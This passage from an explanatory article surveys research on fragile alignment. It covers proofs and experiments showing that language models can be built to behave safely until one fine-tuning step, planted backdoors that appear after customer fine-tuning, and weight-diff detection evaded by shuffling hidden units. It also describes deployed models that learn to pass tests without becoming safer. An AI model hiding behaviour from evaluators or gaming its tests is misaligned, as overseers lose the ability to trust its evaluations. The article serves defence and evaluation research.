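Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The refinement lowered the figure in the last row by another 2.4 points, or about seven answers if the test used 300 requests, which would fit the percentages. Llama Guard measured a larger drop, from 25.0% to 17.7%. Choosing the most sensitive layers doesn't always help. With 4-bit parameters, the failure rate was 6.7% when the researchers refined the model without selecting layers and 9.0% when they selected them.

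The refinement adds about two and a half minutes to 19 minutes of ordinary training, so a developer loses little by trying it. But extra safety training alone left the model with 4-bit parameters with a lower failure rate than the original had at full precision. A developer who expects customers to compress a model could start with extra safety training, and publish refusal results for the compressed versions as well as the original.

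## Two models that behave alike until one update

A developer can test a compressed model before releasing it, but nobody can test in advance every version that customers will make by fine-tuning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that black-box testing of the original model can't guarantee how those versions will behave. Even a tester who can ask the model unlimited questions, but never sees its parameters, can't certify that it will stay aligned after a single gradient step.

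### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman and colleagues define alignment by what a model must not do. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is an answer that the model should never give to it. For example, x might be a request for help with building a bomb, and y any set of working instructions. A model f with parameters p is statically aligned if

f(x; p) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

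Post-update alignment also depends on a set of training examples, U. One gradient step on U changes the parameters from p to p⁺, and the model is aligned after the update if f(x; p⁺) still avoids every pair in O. The formal definition requires this for every step size η, including zero, so any model that meets it is also statically aligned. Bakman and colleagues consider this a minimal requirement, because fine-tuning normally takes many steps and a model that fails after the first is unlikely to stay aligned through the rest.

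### Equal outputs and unequal gradients

The smallest example is a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₂w₁x. In a balanced version, w₁ and w₂ are both 1. In a lopsided version, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both versions return x unchanged, so no input distinguishes them.

Suppose each version now trains on one example, which says that the output for x = 2 should be 1.5 instead of 2. With the squared loss ½(w₂w₁x − y)², the slope for each parameter is the error (0.5) times the input (2) times the other parameter. If the step size is 0.01, each parameter therefore falls by 0.01 times the other, and the outputs at x = 1 become:

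- balanced: (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.01) = 0.9801
- lopsided: (10 − 0.001)(0.1 − 0.1) = 0

The update moved the balanced version slightly toward the example's target, but it made the lopsided version return 0 for every input. If 0 was the forbidden answer at x = 1, both versions were statically aligned before the update, and only the balanced one still is.

Someone who wants a different answer after the update can change how lopsided the model is. If w₁ = c and w₂ = 1/c, the output at x = 1 after the step is

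1 − η(c² + 1/c²) + η².

With the same step size, c = 5 gives 0.7497 and c = 20 gives about −3. The balanced version is the most stable, because c² + 1/c² is smallest when c = 1.

#### The general proof

The proof applies the same idea to a network whose last stage computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and x is a list of features from the earlier layers. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x,

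so a designer can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ without changing any output. Some compression methods use a similar identity to spread out large values before rounding. The replacement does change the gradients, however. After one step on U, the output for a chosen input x₀ is

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄ · x₀)W₂M⁻¹W₂ᵀ − η(W₁x̄)ᵀM(W₁x₀) + η²(W₂W₁x̄)(x̄ · x₀),

where M = AᵀA and x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. M appears only in the two middle terms, so the designer can adjust the output after the update while the output before it, f(x₀), stays the same.

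In the two-parameter model, M is c², and a larger c can only lower the output. With two or more hidden units between W₁ and W₂, the designer can stretch the model along one direction v. This lowers the output if W₁x̄ and W₁x₀ point the same way along v, and raises it if they point opposite ways. Directions of both kinds exist unless W₁x̄ and W₁x₀ are parallel. The output changes smoothly with the amount of stretching, so some amount produces exactly the forbidden answer.

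The sturdy network and its fragile twin then answer every question identically, and a black-box test has to pass both or fail both.

The formal definition requires a model to stay aligned at every step size, which is stricter than this argument needs. Even the balanced two-parameter model fails this requirement, because a step size of 1 takes it to 0. But the proof fixes one step size and gives a fragile twin for it, so the conclusion would still hold if the definition covered only realistic step sizes.

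The proof's simplifications are a more serious limit. The proof uses a simple network that approximates the original model, updates only the last two layers, and measures error with the squared loss. It shows that fragile twins exist, but not how to build one for a language model.

### Deliberately fragile language models

Bakman and colleagues therefore built fragile language models differently, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained each model to behave well with its current parameters and badly with the parameters it would have after one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. TAR simulates fine-tuning in much the same way, but to make good behavior survive it.

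The researchers tried to hide three kinds of failure: answering harmful requests, giving false answers to trivia questions, and revealing facts about fictional authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. For harmful requests, the safety score is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. The table gives results on the trivia and forgotten-facts tests and on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that the researchers kept out of training. Each update was a single step of size 0.0001. GSM8K is a collection of school maths problems.

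| Fragile model and update | AdvBench safety | Trivia accuracy | Forgotten facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.000 |
| Llama, same 32 Alpaca examples | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Llama, other Alpaca examples | 0.094 | 0.081 | 1.000 |
| Llama, Dolly | 0.223 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.000 |
| Mistral, before | 0.948 | 0.614 | 0.000 |
| Mistral, same 32 Alpaca examples | 0.044 | 0.126 | 1.000 |
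| Mistral, other Alpaca examples | 0.232 | 0.141 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, Dolly | 0.080 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.853 | 0.528 | 0.000 |

The original Llama's AdvBench score barely changed, from 0.975 before the updates to between 0.973 and 0.987 after them. The original Mistral's score changed a little more, falling from 0.852 to 0.786 after the step on GSM8K.

The fragile models still functioned after the Alpaca step. The Llama version that revealed its forgotten facts scored 0.927 on a test of world knowledge, down from 0.933. On HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, the fragile Llama's safety score fell from 0.947 to 0.427, a severe but incomplete failure.

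The effect of an update depends heavily on its training data. One step on any general instruction data triggered most of the hidden behaviour, while one step on maths problems triggered hardly any. A tester who tried one step on GSM8K, a maths dataset, would therefore have passed a model that shows the hidden behaviour after one step on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Maths data did trigger the behaviour in versions that the researchers had trained for steps ten times as large. Another language model rated one such Llama's answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the average rose from 1.03 to 4.85 after one GSM8K step.

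Small steps were harder to exploit. When Bakman and colleagues trained fragile models for steps of 0.00001, the models either failed the safety tests before any update or didn't change after one. The single-step result may therefore not apply to fine-tuning with steps this small.

Longer fine-tuning repaired only part of the damage. On fresh Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama's AdvBench score fell to 0.038 after 10 steps and recovered to only 0.317 after 200. A company that fine-tuned this model for an afternoon would probably still end up with an unsafe model.

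### How much a model can hide

A second theorem concerns how many forbidden answers a single update can release. Each forbidden pair adds one equation that the designer's choice of M must satisfy. Bakman and colleagues rewrite these as linear equations with h + 1 unknowns, where h is the number of hidden units. In a two-page summary of the work, they put the limit at h − 1 pairs, so a layer with 1,000 hidden units could release up to 999 forbidden answers in one step. The number of features entering the layer must also grow, because the model needs enough information to treat the forbidden inputs differently.

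To test this on a language model, the researchers attached LoRA matrices of four sizes to Llama-3.2-3B. They trained it to produce meaningless strings of ten tokens, but only after an update. They counted a string as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 10% before the update and at least 90% after it. The largest number of strings the model could hide rose roughly in proportion to the number of trainable parameters.

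The experiment used the same 3-billion-parameter model throughout and varied only the added matrices, although the paper's abstract describes the result as growth with model scale. The result supports the claim that more trainable parameters leave more room for hidden behaviour, but it does not show that a larger model hides more than a small one. Memorised random strings also measure only storage. A general willingness to answer harmful requests may take up much less room than a long list of separate answers, since the fragile models misbehaved on many requests never seen in training.

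### Whether ordinary training could produce a fragile model

Bakman and colleagues made their fragile models on purpose and leave open whether normal training produces anything like them. They think milder forms may occur naturally, such as failures after several harmless updates. The damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals fits that description.

The two-parameter model gives some reason to doubt that the extreme form would arise by accident, at least by the route in the proof. If each parameter falls by k times the other, a gradient step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − k², which is 0.9999 when k = 0.01. A model that starts balanced stays balanced, so training would never move it from (1, 1) to anything like (10, 0.1). Large networks are more complicated and may become fragile in other ways.

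The fragile language models also give slightly different answers from the originals, so a large enough set of questions might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model could add any known benchmark to the training that keeps the model's behaviour good. This reply is strong for public tests but weaker for private ones, although the fragile models did pass tests they hadn't trained on.

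The theorem makes a model's history more important to a company choosing one. Black-box results can't distinguish a sturdy model from a fragile one, but knowing how a model was trained can make one much more likely than the other. An insurer that gets a model directly from a developer it trusts has little reason to suspect that a single update would drastically change the model's behavior. It has more reason to worry about an improved version that an unknown account has uploaded to a model-sharing site.

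### Planted behaviour that appears during fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) examines that second situation. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a model that behaves well until a customer fine-tunes it. The attacker doesn't know what data the customer will use and does nothing after publication.

The researchers planted this kind of behaviour in several small models by training them against simulated fine-tuning. They added random noise to the parameters so that the result would depend less on the customer's choices. They then fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on ordinary datasets. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B complied with.

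| Customer's data | Original model | Model with planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Code | 42.7 | 89.9 |
| Maths | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the planted model looked slightly safer than the original. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the original's refusals too, so the right comparison is with the original after fine-tuning. Against that baseline, the planted behaviour added about 45 to 70 percentage points. Maths data produced the highest rate, though one step on maths problems had barely affected Bakman and colleagues' model. The difference is probably due to the longer fine-tuning and the attacker's broader preparation.

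Gloaguen and colleagues also planted an advertising behaviour, in which a model mentions a fast-food brand in its answers. After fine-tuning on maths, one model mentioned the brand in 65.3% of its answers. Fine-tuning on general instructions left the rate below 1%, because the model learned from those examples to answer without the brand name.

The researchers describe the method as robust to most of the customer's choices, but their advertising results are weaker. On medical questions, the smallest Llama mentioned the brand in 43.6% of answers with the default settings. The rate fell to 8.8% with LoRA, 4.8% with steps five times smaller, and 0.4% with plain gradient descent. An attacker who publishes a popular model can tolerate many failures, since some customers will use the default settings. The experiments covered models of at most 3 billion parameters, because simulating fine-tuning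 takes a lot of computation.

### Trial updates and inspection of the parameters

A black-box tester can get around the theorem by also testing the model after the update, which is the first thing Gloaguen and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a customer could fine-tune briefly, test the result, and stop if something was wrong.

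A trial is informative only if its update resembles the one the company will make. Many fine-tuning programs rescale the gradient so that every parameter moves by a similar amount. If every parameter in the two-parameter models fell by 0.01, the balanced version would still give 0.9801, but the lopsided one would give 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.8991 instead of 0. The insurance company should therefore run its trial with its own claims letters, software and settings, then test for both harmful behaviour and skill at handling claims.

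Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest rounding the parameters or adding random noise to them, two checks that take less compute because they require no training. In the smallest Llama, the planted advertising appeared in 0.3% of answers at full precision and 0.4% after 8-bit rounding, but in 91.8% after 4-bit rounding. With enough random noise, it appeared in 99.1%.

These checks would be harder to interpret for refusals than for advertising. Rounding and noise can weaken refusals even in a model that no one has tampered with, so a customer would have to compare the suspect model with a clean one of the same kind. An attacker who expected the checks might also train the model to pass them.

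#### Reading the difference between two models

Another possibility is to inspect the parameters directly. Researchers have made some progress in doing this for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the public model they came from. Their best method translates the difference between the two sets of parameters into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten included a word that gave away the hidden behaviour.

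Methods that compared the two models' outputs or internal signals on ordinary text often failed once the researchers had trained a backdoored model to behave normally on such text. Comparing the models' parameters mostly still worked. This is encouraging because a model that behaves normally until an update is also hard to detect from how it handles ordinary text.

But Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor from parameter comparison by shuffling the order of the hidden units. Shuffling is a special case of the replacement in Bakman and colleagues' proof, where A is the matrix that reorders the units. It changes the parameters a great deal without changing the outputs. The methods based on internal signals and outputs still worked, but no single method resisted both evasions, so an auditor would do best to use both kinds.

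*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor can often read part of the trigger phrase from the parameters without running the model. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. However, it needs a trusted model for comparison, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

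None of these experiments looked for behaviour that an update switches on. A model with such behaviour has no trigger phrase to find, though the bad behaviour might leave traces in the parameters. An inspector could check the model constructed in the proof for badly unbalanced layers and rebalance them, turning (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1) without changing any output. Rebalancing might not help with the fragile language models, because they came from a different kind of training.

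### Models that keep learning in deployment

Developers usually freeze a model before they test and release it, so a company can run new tests whenever it receives a new version. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers what would happen if a model's parameters changed while people used it. A chatbot that looks up notes about earlier conversations is different, because the notes are part of its input and someone can delete them. The post said that learning by updating parameters during use hadn't yet arrived at scale for frontier models.

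One of its examples is a coding assistant that learns from whether users seem satisfied. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have good reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give in more readily, though nobody has attacked it. The results of tests run before release then no longer describe the assistant in use.

Researchers are already developing ways to train models on real conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses each user's next message as a clue to how good the model's previous answer was. It reports that the model became better at following instructions, but warns that the method can't by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

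Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it drifts too far. The choice of how to measure drift matters. In the two-parameter example, the update moved both versions by exactly 1% of the length of their parameter lists, yet one output changed by 2% and the other by 100%. A limit on the distance between old and new parameters would not have distinguished the two updates, but a limit on changes in behaviour would have, provided that the tests included the right inputs.

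The post also proposes separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. In Bakman and colleagues' proof, every layer except the last two is frozen, but one update to those two is still enough to produce a forbidden answer. Freezing the safety parts would help only if the learning parts couldn't override them.

Another proposal is to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals after each update, which might reveal damage before the model's answers change. Current methods for finding these mechanisms mostly describe a model that does not change. Oxford AIGI also recommends keeping logs of what a model has learnt, so that investigators could trace a failure to the updates that caused it.

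Other researchers try to make each update safer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes choosing training examples by their gradients, which are not available to a black-box test. *SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that existing fine-tuning defences address a single task, while a model that adapts to one field after another can lose a little safety each time.

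Testing after every update would avoid the problem the theorem identifies, but could be expensive for a model that changes all day. Oxford AIGI adds that a model which learns from all its conversations would learn from the tests too, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer.
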